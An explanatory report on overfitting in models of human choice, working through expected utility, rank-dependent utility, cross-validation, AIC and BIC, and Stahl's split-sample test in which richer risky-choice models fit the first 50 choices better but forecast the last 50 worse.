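# Overfitting in models of human choice and the case for held-out test data

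## What a choice model is and how it is fitted and tested

A behavioural choice model is a formula with adjustable parameters that gives the probability of each option a person could choose. Economists and psychologists build such models for choices between gambles, game theorists for moves in games, and political scientists for votes. The modeller collects observed choices, finds the parameter values that match them best, and often offers the closeness of the match, called the in-sample fit, as evidence that the model is right. But a formula with enough parameters will also match accidents of the sample, such as a lapse of attention on one question, and may then predict new choices worse than a simpler formula would. Statisticians call this overfitting, and the usual protection is to keep some data out of the fitting and judge the finished model on those data alone. Tests of theories of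 risky choice have rarely done this. Stahl (2017) observed in *Assessing the Forecast Performance of Models of Choice* that they have mostly measured how well the theories fit and seldom how well they forecast.

### One choice between two gambles

Suppose a person must choose between a long shot, which pays $100 with probability 0.05 and otherwise nothing, and an even bet, which pays $10 with probability 0.5 and otherwise nothing. Both pay $5 on average.

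Expected utility, the standard model in economics, values a gamble at the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their stated probabilities:

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

The utility function u turns money into subjective value. A common choice is a power function, u(x) = x^0.88, where an exponent below 1 means that each further dollar adds a little less than the one before. *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) estimated a median exponent of 0.88 from the choices of 25 graduate students. With this exponent, $100 has a utility of 57.5 and $10 a utility of 7.59, so the long shot is worth 0.05 × 57.5 = 2.88 and the even bet 0.5 × 7.59 = 3.79. The even bet has the higher expected utility, as it would with any exponent below 1.

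Rank-dependent utility, which the economist John Quiggin proposed in 1982, lets people distort the probabilities as well. Tversky and Kahneman used a weighting function with one parameter, γ:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

When γ = 1, the function returns the stated probability unchanged. At 0.61, their median estimate for gains, it raises small probabilities and lowers moderate and large ones, so that 0.05 counts as 0.132 and 0.5 as 0.421. The long shot is now worth 0.132 × 57.5 = 7.57 and the even bet 0.421 × 7.59 = 3.19, so the preference reverses even though the utility function is the same.

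The "rank" in the name matters once a gamble has three or more outcomes. The model distorts cumulative probabilities rather than each probability separately, because separate distortion can make a gamble look better than another that is plainly superior to it. The weight on an outcome is w(chance of doing at least this well) minus w(chance of doing strictly better). For a gamble with a 5% chance of $100, a 45% chance of $10 and a 50% chance of nothing, the weight on $100 is w(0.05) = 0.132, and the weight on $10 is w(0.5) − w(0.05) = 0.289, well under its stated probability of 0.45. The weight on getting nothing is the remaining 0.579.

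Cumulative prospect theory, Tversky and Kahneman's own model, is the same as rank-dependent utility when all outcomes are gains. It treats losses separately, with their own weighting curve (median parameter 0.69) and a coefficient that makes a loss count about 2.25 times as much as an equal gain. Even when the models are the same, parameter estimates do not always carry over from one paper to another. Stahl accumulates probabilities from the worst outcome upwards, whereas Tversky and Kahneman start from the best. With the same curve and the same γ of 0.61, the long shot's prize gets a weight of 0.207 when accumulation starts from the worst outcome and 0.132 when it starts from the best.

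Tversky and Kahneman's formula gives a cash value of about $37 for a 50% chance of $100, and the median subject valued it at $36. For the long shot, the formula gives about $10, while the median subject's value was $14. Tversky and Kahneman were wary of such estimates. They wrote that the theory has too many parameters to estimate for each person if it is left unconstrained, but that if a specific functional form is assumed, any test of the theory also tests that form.

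### From values to probabilities

People given the same choice twice do not always answer alike, so a model that predicts a single option with certainty will sooner or later be wrong. One contrary choice is then enough to give the whole dataset a probability of zero, as Bland notes in *Computing Quantal Response Equilibrium*. Modellers therefore add a rule that turns values into probabilities. The most common is the logit rule. For options A and B with values V(A) and V(B),

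P(A) = exp(λV(A)) / [exp(λV(A)) + exp(λV(B))]

Only the difference between the two values matters, and mistakes become rarer as they become more costly. The parameter λ, the precision, sets how sharply choice responds to that difference. At zero the person picks at random. As λ grows, the probability of choosing the better option approaches 1. For the two gambles above:

| | Expected utility | Rank-dependent utility |
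|---|---|---|
| Value of the long shot | 2.88 | 7.57 |
| Value of the even bet | 3.79 | 3.19 |
| Probability of choosing the long shot, λ = 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The same, λ = 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| The same, λ = 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.90 |
| The same, λ = 2 | 0.14 | above 0.99 |

The precision parameter λ is meaningful only relative to the units of value. Multiplying every value by ten and dividing λ by ten leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. It is also not obvious that precision is a stable trait of people. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, caution that there is no prior reason to expect the precision that predicts well in one experiment to do so in another with different subjects and payment rules. This is a problem for anyone who wants to apply a fitted model in a new setting.

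### Log-likelihood, maximum likelihood and nesting

Suppose the person faces the same pair of gambles five times and picks the long shot three times and the even bet twice. The likelihood of this record is the product of the probabilities that the model gave to each choice made. Products of many probabilities become unmanageably small, so modellers add logarithms instead:

LL = Σ ln P(the option actually chosen)

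The sum is zero for a model that correctly predicted every choice with certainty, and negative otherwise. With λ = 0.5, expected utility gives the record a log-likelihood of 3 ln 0.39 + 2 ln 0.61, or about −3.82. Rank-dependent utility gives it 3 ln 0.90 + 2 ln 0.10, or about −4.91. Rank-dependent utility scores worse even though it assigns a higher probability to the option the person chose more often. It gave the two even-bet choices a probability of only 0.10 each, and log-likelihood falls sharply when a model assigns a low probability to a choice the person made. A model that gave each option a probability of 0.5 would score −3.47, which is better than both.

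These scores are for parameter values fixed in advance. Maximum likelihood fitting searches for the values that bring the log-likelihood as close to zero as possible. With the utility exponent held at 0.88 and the other parameters free, expected utility has only the precision λ to adjust. Because expected utility ranks the long shot lower, no value of λ can raise the long shot's probability above one half. The best fit is therefore λ = 0, the coin toss, with a log-likelihood of −3.47. For rank-dependent utility, keeping γ at 0.61 and lowering λ to about 0.09 gives the long shot a probability of 0.6, which matches the observed frequency. The log-likelihood is then −3.37, the highest possible for any model that gives the same probability on all five occasions.

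(Expected utility could reach −3.37 as well if its exponent were free to rise above 1, which would describe a person who enjoys risk. And many pairs of γ and λ give the same 0.6. Five repetitions of one question cannot tell these accounts apart, which is why experimenters use many different gambles.)

The rank-dependent model could not have fit worse than expected utility in this comparison. Setting γ = 1 turns it into expected utility, so it can produce every set of probabilities that expected utility can, and its best fit to any data set is at least as good. Statisticians say that the larger model nests the smaller one. Suppose a person decides by tossing a fair coin, and so distorts no probabilities at all. Half the time, this person will pick the long shot in at least three of five choices, and the rank-dependent model will fit better. The other half of the time, the two models will tie.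 Ties are rare with real data because almost any sample contains some irregularity that an extra parameter can fit, so the only question is how much better the larger model will fit.

### Two models of games

In a game the value of an option depends on what others do, so a model needs an account of beliefs as well as of choice. Level-k models assume that people reason a limited number of steps. A level-0 player picks without strategy, a level-1 player makes the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player the best reply to level 1, and so on. Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, had groups of 15 to 18 people each name a number from 0 to 100, with a prize for the number closest to some multiple m of the average. If level 0 stands for a guess of 50, then

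choice of a level-k player = 50 × m^k

With m = 2/3, a level-1 player chooses about 33 and a level-2 player about 22. Standard equilibrium reasoning leads to zero. In the sessions with multiples of 1/2 and 2/3, almost half of the first-round choices were near the level-1 or level-2 values, and nobody chose zero. The formula on its own predicts one number with certainty, so the model needs added noise before likelihoods can be used. Healy and Park (2022), in *Model Selection Accuracy in Behavioral Game Theory*, let the player make the best reply most of the time and follow the logit rule otherwise, which gives the model three parameters.

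Quantal response equilibrium, which McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, introduced and fitted to experimental data by maximum likelihood, puts no limit on reasoning and places the noise in everyone's choices. Each player follows the logit rule and correctly expects the others to do the same. If σᵢ(a) is the probability that player i takes action a, and uᵢ(a, σⱼ) is the average payoff of that action against the opponent's probabilities σⱼ, then for both players at once

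σᵢ(a) = exp(λuᵢ(a, σⱼ)) / Σ exp(λuᵢ(b, σⱼ)), summing over all actions b open to i

The probabilities appear on both sides of the equation, as behaviour on the left and as beliefs on the right, and an equilibrium is a set of probabilities at which the two agree. Goeree and colleagues use a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays each player 7 and mutual defection 4, while a lone defector gets 12 and the partner nothing. A player therefore earns 5 less by cooperating than by defecting if the other cooperates, and 4 less if the other defects. At λ = 0.4 the equilibrium rate of cooperation is about 0.16 (they give it as roughly 0.15). A player who expects 16% cooperation earns 4.16 less on average by cooperating, and the logit rule then gives a 16% chance of cooperating, which matches the expectation. With these payoffs, the cooperation rate cannot exceed one half at any level of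 precision, although Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) proved in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that the general theory, with less restricted errors, can match any behaviour.

Neither level-k nor quantal response equilibrium is a special case of the other, so neither is guaranteed to fit the data used to estimate them better. Both can still fit noise, and counting a model's parameters may not reveal how much.

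### Held-out data and cross-validation

The simplest remedy is to divide the data before fitting anything. The modeller fits the parameters on training data. If there are several models, the modeller chooses among them using validation data. Test data, also called the held-out test set, are used only to score the chosen model. With 100 choices from one person, a modeller might fit expected utility and three versions of rank-dependent utility on 60 choices, compare the four on another 20, and compute the best model's log-likelihood on the last 20. The parameters stay fixed during that last step, so an extra parameter improves the score if it captures a real pattern in the person's choices, and usually lowers it if it captures an accident of the first 60. A larger model is therefore no longer guaranteed to score at least as well as a smaller one it contains.

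Splitting is expensive when each person supplies only a few dozen choices, and the verdict may hang on which 20 happened to land in the test set. Cross-validation lets every observation take a turn at testing. Five-fold cross-validation of a single model on 100 choices runs as follows:

1. Divide the choices at random into five groups, or folds, of 20.
2. Set one fold aside and fit the model to the other 80 choices.
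3. With those parameters, compute the log-likelihood of the 20 choices set aside.
4. Repeat for each of the other folds, fitting afresh every time, and add up the five scores.

Each choice has now received one prediction from a model fitted without it. In leave-one-out cross-validation, each fold contains a single observation. For simulated players of 12 games, Healy and Park fit each model to 11 games and score it on the twelfth, repeating this 12 times so that each game is left out once. They also use the term "two-fold cross-validation" for fitting on six games and scoring on the other six, but they do not then swap the halves, so under the usual definition this is a single held-out split.

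Five fits also produce five sets of parameters, and the researcher will go on to use none of them. Instead, the researcher fits the model once more, to all 100 choices, and uses that version. The cross-validated score therefore describes the procedure for building a model rather than any one fitted version of it. *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction using gene expression profiles in high-dimensional microarray data* makes this point about medical classifiers, and it applies equally to models of choice.

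Cross-validated scores can mislead when they are also used to choose the model. If a modeller cross-validates twenty models and reports the best score, that score partly reflects luck, just as the best of twenty coin-tossers looks skilled. Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, tested this with random data in which the two classes did not differ. When they tuned classifiers to minimise the cross-validated error, that error was lower than the classifiers' error on fresh data. Nested cross-validation removed almost all of the bias.

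Nested cross-validation puts one loop inside another, the inner one for choosing and the outer one for scoring. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) illustrates it with five outer folds and two inner ones. Applied to the 100 choices and four candidate models, it goes like this:

1. Set aside an outer fold of 20 choices.
2. Split the remaining 80 into two halves. Fit each candidate on one half, score it on the other, swap the halves, and add the two scores.
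3. Take the candidate with the best total and refit it to all 80 choices.
4. Score it on the 20 choices set aside, which had no part in either the fitting or the choosing.
5. Repeat for the other four outer folds.

This takes 45 fits where a single split would take four. The outer rounds may also disagree, with expected utility winning in three and some rank-dependent version in two. That is no defect, because the result estimates how well the whole routine of tuning and choosing performs. Where the aim is only to choose a model, and not to report how good it is, the outer loop may be wasted effort: *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications* (2018) argues as much for classifiers. (Some statisticians use the same name for something else. In Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani's *Cross-validation* (2021), the nested procedure estimates how far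 the cross-validation score itself is likely to be off.)

### Leakage

All of these procedures fail if information about the test data influences how the model is fitted or selected, a problem called leakage. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) defines leakage by its effect, as a spurious relationship between predictors and outcome that comes from how researchers collected, sampled or prepared the data. It brings together 20 papers from 17 fields that documented errors in research using machine learning. The errors affected 329 studies, and leakage was reported in every field.

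Whether a split between training and test data leaks information can depend on what the modeller wants to predict. Dividing each person's choices between the two sets is sound if the aim is to predict more choices by the same people. If the aim is to predict choices by new people, that split leaks because the model has already been fitted to choices by the people in the test set, so all of a person's choices must go in the same set. Nested cross-validation does not prevent this leak because, as *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) notes, it cannot repair an outer split that puts members of one group on both sides.

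The modeller's own judgement is harder to keep separate from the test data. A nested loop can repeat an automatic search inside every training set, but it cannot repeat a search that the modeller did by hand, such as trying out different weighting functions. *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (2024) observes that people who tune informally may not remember which settings they tried. In the study of choice, someone else may have done the tuning decades earlier. If a theorist shaped a weighting function to suit a famous set of gambles, every later split of those gambles puts some of the data that helped shape the model into the test set.

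## Why a model looks better on the data it was fitted to

Researchers found long ago that a formula predicts the people in the sample it was fitted to better than it predicts anyone else. Stone (1974), in *Cross-Validatory Choice and Assessment of Statistical Predictions*, mentions a 1931 educational study whose author split a sample at random, built a predictor on one part, and measured how much its correlation with the outcome fell in the other. A 1941 study of success in marriage found a similar drop, and its size depended strongly on how the researcher had built the predictor. Efron (1983) treats it as a familiar fact of ordinary regression that the measured error is too low when the same data are used to build a rule and to evaluate it. For squared error, a short calculation shows exactly how much too low it is.

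### The gap between training error and test error

Suppose a person states a cash value for each of n gambles. The answer to gamble i, written yᵢ, is a true mean μᵢ plus random noise with variance σ². A modeller fits a formula to the n answers and obtains a fitted value ŷᵢ for each gamble. The person then values the same gambles again, and the new answers y*ᵢ have the same true means but fresh noise. Janson, Fithian and Hastie (2013), in *Effective Degrees of Freedom*, prove what follows in a few lines. The expected squared error on a new answer is

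E(y*ᵢ − ŷᵢ)² = σ² + E(μᵢ − ŷᵢ)²

because the fresh noise has nothing to do with the fitted value. The noise in the original answer does, since that answer went into the fitting. The expected squared error on the original answer is therefore smaller:

E(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² = σ² + E(μᵢ − ŷᵢ)² − 2Cov(yᵢ, ŷᵢ)

The covariance measures how closely the fitted value follows the answer's own noise. Subtracting one line from the other and averaging over the gambles gives the gap, which statisticians call optimism:

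test error − training error = (2/n) × Σ Cov(yᵢ, ŷᵢ)

This theorem, which Efron published in 1986, holds for any method of fitting, whether or not the model is right. *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning* (2024) describes the covariance as the "self-influence" of a response on its own fitted value. If a lapse of attention adds a dollar to the answer for one gamble, self-influence is how far the fitted value for that gamble moves. In a linear model with p parameters fitted by least squares, the covariances add up to pσ², so the gap is 2pσ²/n. *When Does More Regularization Imply Fewer Degrees of Freedom?* (2013) gives it in this form. Each parameter adds 2σ²/n to the gap, even if it describes nothing real.

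Suppose ten gambles have the same true value to a person, and the noise in the person's answers has a variance of 1. One modeller predicts every answer with the average of the ten. Adding a dollar to one answer moves that average by ten cents, so each covariance is 0.1, their sum is 1, and the gap is 0.2. The expected training error is 0.9 and the expected test error is 1.1. Another modeller gives each gamble its own value, equal to the observed answer. This model has ten parameters and a training error of zero. Its expected test error is 2, nearly twice that of the first model, because the noise in the new answer adds 1 and the noise in the old answer, which the modeller has treated as part of the gamble's value, adds another 1.

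If the true values of the ten gambles differ, the single average misses these differences. Its training error rises to 0.9 + τ² and its test error to 1.1 + τ², where τ² is the average squared distance of the true values from their own mean. The ten separate values still have a test error of 2, so they predict better once τ² exceeds 0.9. The more complex model is therefore sometimes justified, but training error cannot show when, because it is zero for the ten-value model whatever τ² is.

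The gap between a model's fit to its own data and its fit to new data can be very small or very large. *Choosing Prediction Over Explanation in Psychology* (Yarkoni and Westfall, 2017) reports average values of R², the share of the variation in an outcome that a regression accounts for. With 200 people and five strong predictors, R² was 0.32 in the sample used for fitting and 0.30 on new data. With 50 people and 20 weak predictors, it was 0.45 in the sample and 0.02 on new data. The best possible equation with those 20 predictors would have reached only 0.07. The usual "adjusted" R² would also be about 0.07, more than three times what the fitted equation achieves on new data.

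Efron's formula covers new answers to the same gambles. *On Measuring Model Complexity in Heteroscedastic Linear Regression* (2022) points out that the classical measure needs adjustment for predictions at new inputs, which for a choice model are new gambles. A flexible model can fail more completely on these. If it fits a separate value to each of ten gambles, it has no basis for predicting the answer to an eleventh, as a fitted utility function would.

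### Bias and variance

Test error has three components. The noise in the new answers sets a floor that no model can get below. Squared bias is the error that would remain if the modeller could average the model's fitted values over endless repetitions of the experiment. Variance is the amount by which the fitted values jump about from one repetition to the next. For the ten gambles they are:

| | One average for all gambles | A separate value for each |
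|---|---|---|
| Noise in the new answers | 1 | 1 |
| Squared bias | τ² | 0 |
| Variance of the fitted values | 0.1 | 1 |
| Test error | 1.1 + τ² | 2 |

Adding parameters usually lowers the bias and raises the variance. The textbook chapter *Model Comparison* illustrates the trade-off with simulated data from a cubic curve plus noise. Straight lines fitted to these data had a systematic error that averaging over more samples did not remove. Polynomials of third order and above were right on average, but the fitted curve varied more between samples as the order increased. Total error was lowest for third-order polynomials, which have the same order as the true curve.

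A correct model can still have a higher test error than a false one. When τ² is 0.5, the gambles differ, so the ten-value model is correct and the single average is false. But with one answer to each gamble, the single average has the lower test error, 1.6 against 2. With five answers to each gamble, the variances fall to a fifth and the biases don't change. The test error is then 1.52 for the single average and 1.2 for the ten-value model.

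Ding, Tarokh and Yang (2018), in *Model Selection Techniques*, find the same reversal in simulated time series where each value depends on the ten before it. The model that uses ten earlier values predicts best with 2,000 or 3,000 observations, but not with 100 or 500, which are too few to estimate its many parameters well. So when expected utility predicts held-out choices better than rank-dependent utility, people may still distort probabilities, and the sample may have been too small to estimate the distortion well enough to improve predictions.

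### AIC and BIC

Held-out data measure test error directly, but they leave fewer observations for fitting. The alternative is to fit the model to everything and add an estimate of the optimism. When noise is normal with a known variance, −2 times the log-likelihood equals the summed squared error divided by σ², plus a constant. The summed gap of 2pσ² then becomes 2p. In 1973 the statistician Hirotugu Akaike showed that the same correction holds approximately for models fitted by maximum likelihood in general, which includes models of choice. His criterion is

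AIC = −2 ln L + 2K

where L is the maximised likelihood and K the number of fitted parameters. Lower values are better.

Akaike started from the Kullback–Leibler distance, the average amount by which a model's log probability for an outcome falls short of the log probability under the data-generating process. The average log probability under that process is the same for every candidate model, so ranking the candidates requires only their expected log-likelihood on fresh data. The maximised log-likelihood overestimates this by about K, the number of fitted parameters. Half of the excess arises because the fitted parameters match the sample better than the true ones do, and half because they match fresh data worse. In the gamble example, the single average has an error of 0.9 on the sample and 1.1 on fresh data, each 0.1 away from the error of 1 that a modeller who knew the true value would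 make.

The approximation needs a sample that is large relative to K and a candidate model reasonably close to the truth. It can fail badly in small samples. If a person picks the long shot five times out of five, maximum likelihood sets its probability at 1, so a single later choice of the other option has a log-likelihood of minus infinity. For small samples, *Model Comparison* gives a corrected version that statisticians developed for regression, with a penalty of 2K × N/(N − K − 1) for N observations. With four parameters and 20 observations, the penalty is 10.7 instead of 8. The chapter repeats the advice to use this version whenever there are fewer than 40 observations per parameter.

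The Bayesian information criterion comes from a different question, namely which model is most probable given the data. Schwarz (1978), in *Estimating the Dimension of a Model*, derived it from the terms of the Bayesian answer that dominate in large samples:

BIC = −2 ln L + K ln n

A Bayesian judges a model by its likelihood averaged over all parameter values thought possible beforehand, rather than at the best-fitting values. With n observations, only a range of values about 1/√n wide fits well, so each parameter multiplies the average by a factor proportional to 1/√n. On the scale of −2 ln L, that adds ln n per parameter. Prior beliefs about the parameters also affect the average, but their effect does not grow with n, and Schwarz's formula leaves it out.

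BIC penalizes extra parameters more heavily than AIC when there are at least eight observations. The difference matters most when one candidate model is true and another adds a useless parameter to it. In large samples, the useless parameter lowers −2 ln L by a random amount that exceeds 2, AIC's penalty for one parameter, about 16% of the time. AIC then chooses the larger model, and *Model selection for stochastic dynamics* (2025) stresses that the chance of this does not shrink as data accumulate. Under BIC the chance does shrink, because the penalty grows with n.

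| | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Predict fresh data well | Find the smallest true model |
| Main assumptions | Large sample; candidates close to the truth | Large sample; a true model among the candidates |
| Penalty per parameter, n = 100 | 2 | 4.6 |
| Chance of adding one useless parameter, n = 100 | 16% | 3% |
| The same, n = 10,000 | 16% | 0.2% |

*A Prediction Divergence Criterion for Model Selection* (2015) warns that criteria built to find the true model, as BIC is, may underfit in finite samples and so predict worse. In the gambles example, with τ² at 0.5 and five answers to each gamble, replacing the single average with a separate value for each of the ten gambles lowers −2 ln L by 34 on average. The nine extra parameters add 18 to the AIC penalty and 35.2 to the BIC penalty. A modeller using AIC would therefore usually choose the ten-value model, which has the lower test error,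 but one using BIC would choose the single average about half the time.

No criterion fully combines both strengths. *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (2009) reports a proof by Yang (2005), for regression, that a procedure certain to find the true model in the long run cannot also have a worst-case prediction error that shrinks at the best possible rate. The choice of criterion therefore depends on the purpose. Ding and colleagues observe that, for prediction, it does no harm if the chosen model beat several close competitors only by luck. The luck becomes a problem if a psychologist then reads the model as an account of how people think. Few theorists believe that people literally choose by a power function and a logit rule, so BIC's assumption that one of the candidates is the true model is hard to defend for choice models. AIC's aim of accurate prediction suits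 these models better and is close to that of cross-validation. In large samples, AIC and leave-one-out cross-validation select the same model.

### Why a parameter count can mislead

Both penalties depend on K, which is an incomplete measure of flexibility. *Model Comparison*, citing Myung and Pitt (1997), explains that flexibility also depends on the range of values each parameter may take and the form of the equation. For instance, expected utility can favour the long shot over the even bet only if the utility exponent may exceed 1, but allowing higher exponents doesn't change the number of parameters. The effect of form appears in two models of how listeners combine lip movements with sound to identify a syllable, which psychologists have compared. Both models have the same number of parameters, but the one that combines the two sources nonlinearly can fit a wider range of data.

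Researchers disagree about how much a model's form matters in practice. In *Reassessing the fitting propensity of factor models*, Bonifay, Cai and colleagues examined models that explain the correlations among test items by a few underlying traits. They fitted three such models, each with 48 free parameters, to 10,000 random correlation matrices. The models met the same standard of fit on 41.7%, 35.0% and 29.6% of the matrices. Bader and Moshagen (2022) had concluded from three million random matrices that the number of parameters explained nearly all such differences, but Bonifay and colleagues reply that those comparisons did not hold that number constant. Their own study did, so it tests the effect of form more directly, although many of its random matrices contain patterns of correlation that real test scores would rarely show.

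Dividing the sum of the covariances in Efron's formula by σ² gives the "effective degrees of freedom", which equals p for a linear model fitted by least squares. For other procedures it can differ greatly from any count of parameters. Janson and colleagues give an example with two observations. They fit one model in which the first mean is free and the second is zero, and another in which the reverse holds, then keep whichever fits better. Each model has one parameter, and the unrestricted model has only two. When both true means are 10,000 and the noise variance is 1, the effective degrees of freedom are about 5,630. Tiny differences in the noise determine which fitted value is near 10,000 and which is zero, so the fit is extremely sensitive to noise. This sensitivity comes from choosing between the models, which adds no parameter to either of them.

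### Choosing the best of many specifications

Choosing among models flatters the winner even when there is nothing to fit. Suppose a person decides by tossing a coin, and a modeller tries out fixed rules for predicting the choices, such as "takes the gamble with the larger prize". Each rule is right half the time in the long run. If the rules' predictions are unrelated to one another, the best rule will on average score as follows:

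| Rules tried | Best score on 20 choices | Best score on 200 choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 63% | 54% |
| 20 | 71% | 57% |
| 1,000 | 85% | 61% |

Each of these winners would fall back to 50% on new choices. A larger sample reduces the illusion but does not remove it. Choice modellers quickly reach this many specifications, since three utility functions, four weighting functions and two choice rules already make 24 combinations. These would resemble one another, so luck would contribute less to the winner's score than it would with 24 unrelated rules. But each combination also has its own parameters to fit, and these can pick up chance patterns in the sample.

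Tibshirani (2014), in *Degrees of Freedom and Model Search*, works out the cost of a search in units of parameters. In one simulation with ten candidate variables, the procedure that picks the best-fitting subset chose just under three variables on average and used about nine degrees of freedom. His formula also shows what happens when AIC guides the search. Take 100 uncorrelated variables, none of which has any effect, and keep each one that lowers AIC. About 16 will get in by chance. The AIC penalty covers 16 parameters, but the optimism of the result is that of about 57. (A search need not cost extra if the procedure also pulls its estimates towards zero. For one popular method of this kind, the lasso, the degrees of freedom equal the average number of variables it selects.)

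Much of the searching in behavioural research does not appear in the published equation. Yarkoni and Westfall use the term "procedural overfitting" for letting the results guide which participants to exclude, which outcome to analyse or when to stop collecting data. They cite a survey in which 38% of psychologists admitted deciding on exclusions after seeing how these affected the results, and 46% admitted selectively reporting studies that worked. AIC and BIC cannot correct for this, because K includes only the final model's parameters.

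### Reusing a test set

Held-out data give an unbiased estimate of a model's accuracy when the modeller settled on the model beforehand. If the modeller looks at the score, changes the weighting function and tests again on the same choices, the test set has become part of the search, and the coin-toss table applies to it too. The same problem arises whether one person tries 20 rules or 20 research groups each try one on a shared dataset and only the best result is published.

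Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, compared two versions of a classifier on 13 standard classification problems. One version had a single scale setting for all the input variables, and the other had a separate setting for each, so the first was a special case of the second. They tuned both by leave-one-out cross-validation. The more adjustable version had the better cross-validation score on 11 of the 13 problems but the lower error on separate test data on only three. On a heart disease dataset, its cross-validated squared error was 37.0, compared with 42.6 for the simpler version, yet it misclassified 22.8% of the test cases, compared with 16.7% for the simpler version. Cross-validation had guarded against overfitting the classifier's parameters, but the tuning had overfitted the cross-validation score.

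Cawley and Talbot also tested a common shortcut, in which the researcher tunes the settings once on all the data and then cross-validates with those settings. The reported error was too low on all 13 problems, even though there were only two settings to tune. For a breast cancer dataset it was 26.3%, against 27.5% when they repeated the tuning inside each fold. This gap of 1.2 percentage points is about as large as many of the differences between competing methods. Such a bias doesn't necessarily cancel out when methods are compared. With another shortcut, which reuses typical settings from the first five splits, the bias was larger for some classifiers than for others and was greatest where the tuning was least reliable.

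Stone wrote in 1974 that assessing a model chosen by leave-one-out cross-validation requires a "two-deep" analysis, which amounts to nested cross-validation with one observation in every fold. For 100 choices, that means fitting every candidate model to each of the 4,950 samples that leave out two choices. Larger folds need far fewer fits. Once the modeller has used a test set to revise a model, an unbiased score for the revised model requires fresh data, even if the analysis is two-deep. In an experiment on choice, that may mean asking the same people another set of questions.

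## Split-sample tests on laboratory choices

Stahl ran a held-out test on data from an experiment that the economists Hey and Orme published in 1994. Each of 80 people chose one gamble from each of 100 different pairs, with prizes of £0, £10, £20 and £30. At the end, the experimenters drew one of the person's pairs at random and played out the chosen gamble. The two gambles in a pair differed in expected value by about £1.50 on average, and only one pair in 100 counted, so a careless answer cost about 1.5 pence. Stahl suspects that these stakes were too low to ensure careful answers. If so, the data contain a lot of noise that a flexible model could fit.

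Hey and Orme fitted a range of theories to each person's choices and concluded that expected utility plus noise was a reasonable approximation. Stahl later examined how well the models forecast choices.

### Fifty choices to fit and fifty to forecast

Forecasters usually have data on past behaviour and want to predict later behaviour, so Stahl fitted each model to a person's first 50 choices and tested it on the last 50. Because there were only four possible prizes, he could estimate utilities without assuming a formula. He set the utility of £0 at 0 and that of £30 at 1 and estimated the other two. Expected utility therefore has three parameters per person: the two estimated utilities and the precision λ. The three rank-dependent models differ in their weighting function. One uses a symmetric curve that always leaves a probability of 0.5 unchanged, one uses Tversky and Kahneman's curve,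 and the richest uses a two-parameter curve that allows a wider range of shapes.

| Model | Parameters per person | Log-likelihood, first 50 | Average probability per choice | Log-likelihood, last 50 | Average probability per choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 3 | −1,575.84 | 0.67 | −1,719.86 | 0.65 |
| Rank-dependent, symmetric | 4 | −1,458.60 | 0.69 | −1,728.34 | 0.65 |
| Rank-dependent, Tversky–Kahneman | 4 | −1,438.50 | 0.70 | −1,844.27 | 0.63 |
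| Rank-dependent, two-parameter | 5 | −1,395.87 | 0.71 | −1,900.69 | 0.62 |

(The probabilities are geometric means over the 4,000 choices in each half. A coin toss would score 0.50.)

The ranking on the last 50 choices is the exact reverse of the ranking on the first 50. A conventional significance test on the first 50 choices alone would not have revealed the problem, because it rejects expected utility in favour of the two-parameter model for 38 of the 80 people. Stahl got qualitatively the same results when he fitted the models to 75 choices and tested them on 25.

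Some of the reversals are more convincing than others. The symmetric model nearly ties with expected utility, trailing by 8.48 points over 4,000 choices, about what a model would lose on a single choice to which it had given a probability of 1 in 5,000. The other two trail by 124 and 181 points, but because log-likelihood has no lower limit, a few confident mistakes could account for much of even these deficits. Stahl therefore added a bounded measure. He sorted the forecasts into 26 bins by predicted probability and checked whether people chose the gamble about as often as the model predicted. Expected utility again came first and the two-parameter model last. However, this measure shows only whether the probabilities are right on average within each bin, and gives no credit for forecasts that better distinguish one choice from another.

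### What AIC and BIC would have chosen

In principle, AIC and BIC should have revealed this without held-out data. Stahl reports neither, so the values below were calculated for this report from his training figures, using 50 choices per person and the parameter counts given above. They are summed over the 80 people, and lower values are better.

| Model | AIC | AIC with small-sample correction | BIC | Rank on held-out choices |
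|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 3,631.7 | 3,673.4 | 4,090.6 | 1 |
| Symmetric | 3,557.2 | 3,628.3 | 4,169.0 | 2 |
| Tversky–Kahneman | 3,517.0 | 3,588.1 | 4,128.8 | 3 |
| Two-parameter | 3,591.7 | 3,700.8 | 4,356.5 | 4 |

The Tversky–Kahneman model has the best AIC, with or without the small-sample correction, but it forecasts worse than expected utility. AIC's penalty of one point of log-likelihood per parameter implies that expected utility should have lost 240 points on the second half, but it lost only 144. The Tversky–Kahneman model lost 406 points rather than the expected 320, and the two-parameter model lost 505 rather than 400. The two halves contain different gambles, so differences in how hard they were to predict may explain some of these discrepancies. But there were only 10 to 17 choices per parameter, too few to rely on AIC's large-sample approximation.

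BIC ranks expected utility first of the four models, and that model forecast best. This is only one success, however, and BIC ranks the Tversky–Kahneman model above the symmetric model even though the symmetric model forecast much better.

### Overfitting or a change in behaviour

The reversal may also have occurred because people changed how they chose in the second half of the experiment, in which case even a perfect description of their first 50 choices would have led to wrong predictions about later ones. Stahl suggests, for instance, that they may have tried different rules of thumb for the first dozen choices before settling on one.

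He tested for stability by refitting each model to the last 50 choices and comparing the new fit with the forecast. The new fit beat the forecast by 457 points for expected utility and by 886 for the two-parameter model. When he tested whether each person's earlier parameters still held, 52.5% of people failed under expected utility and about 69% failed under each of the two richest models.

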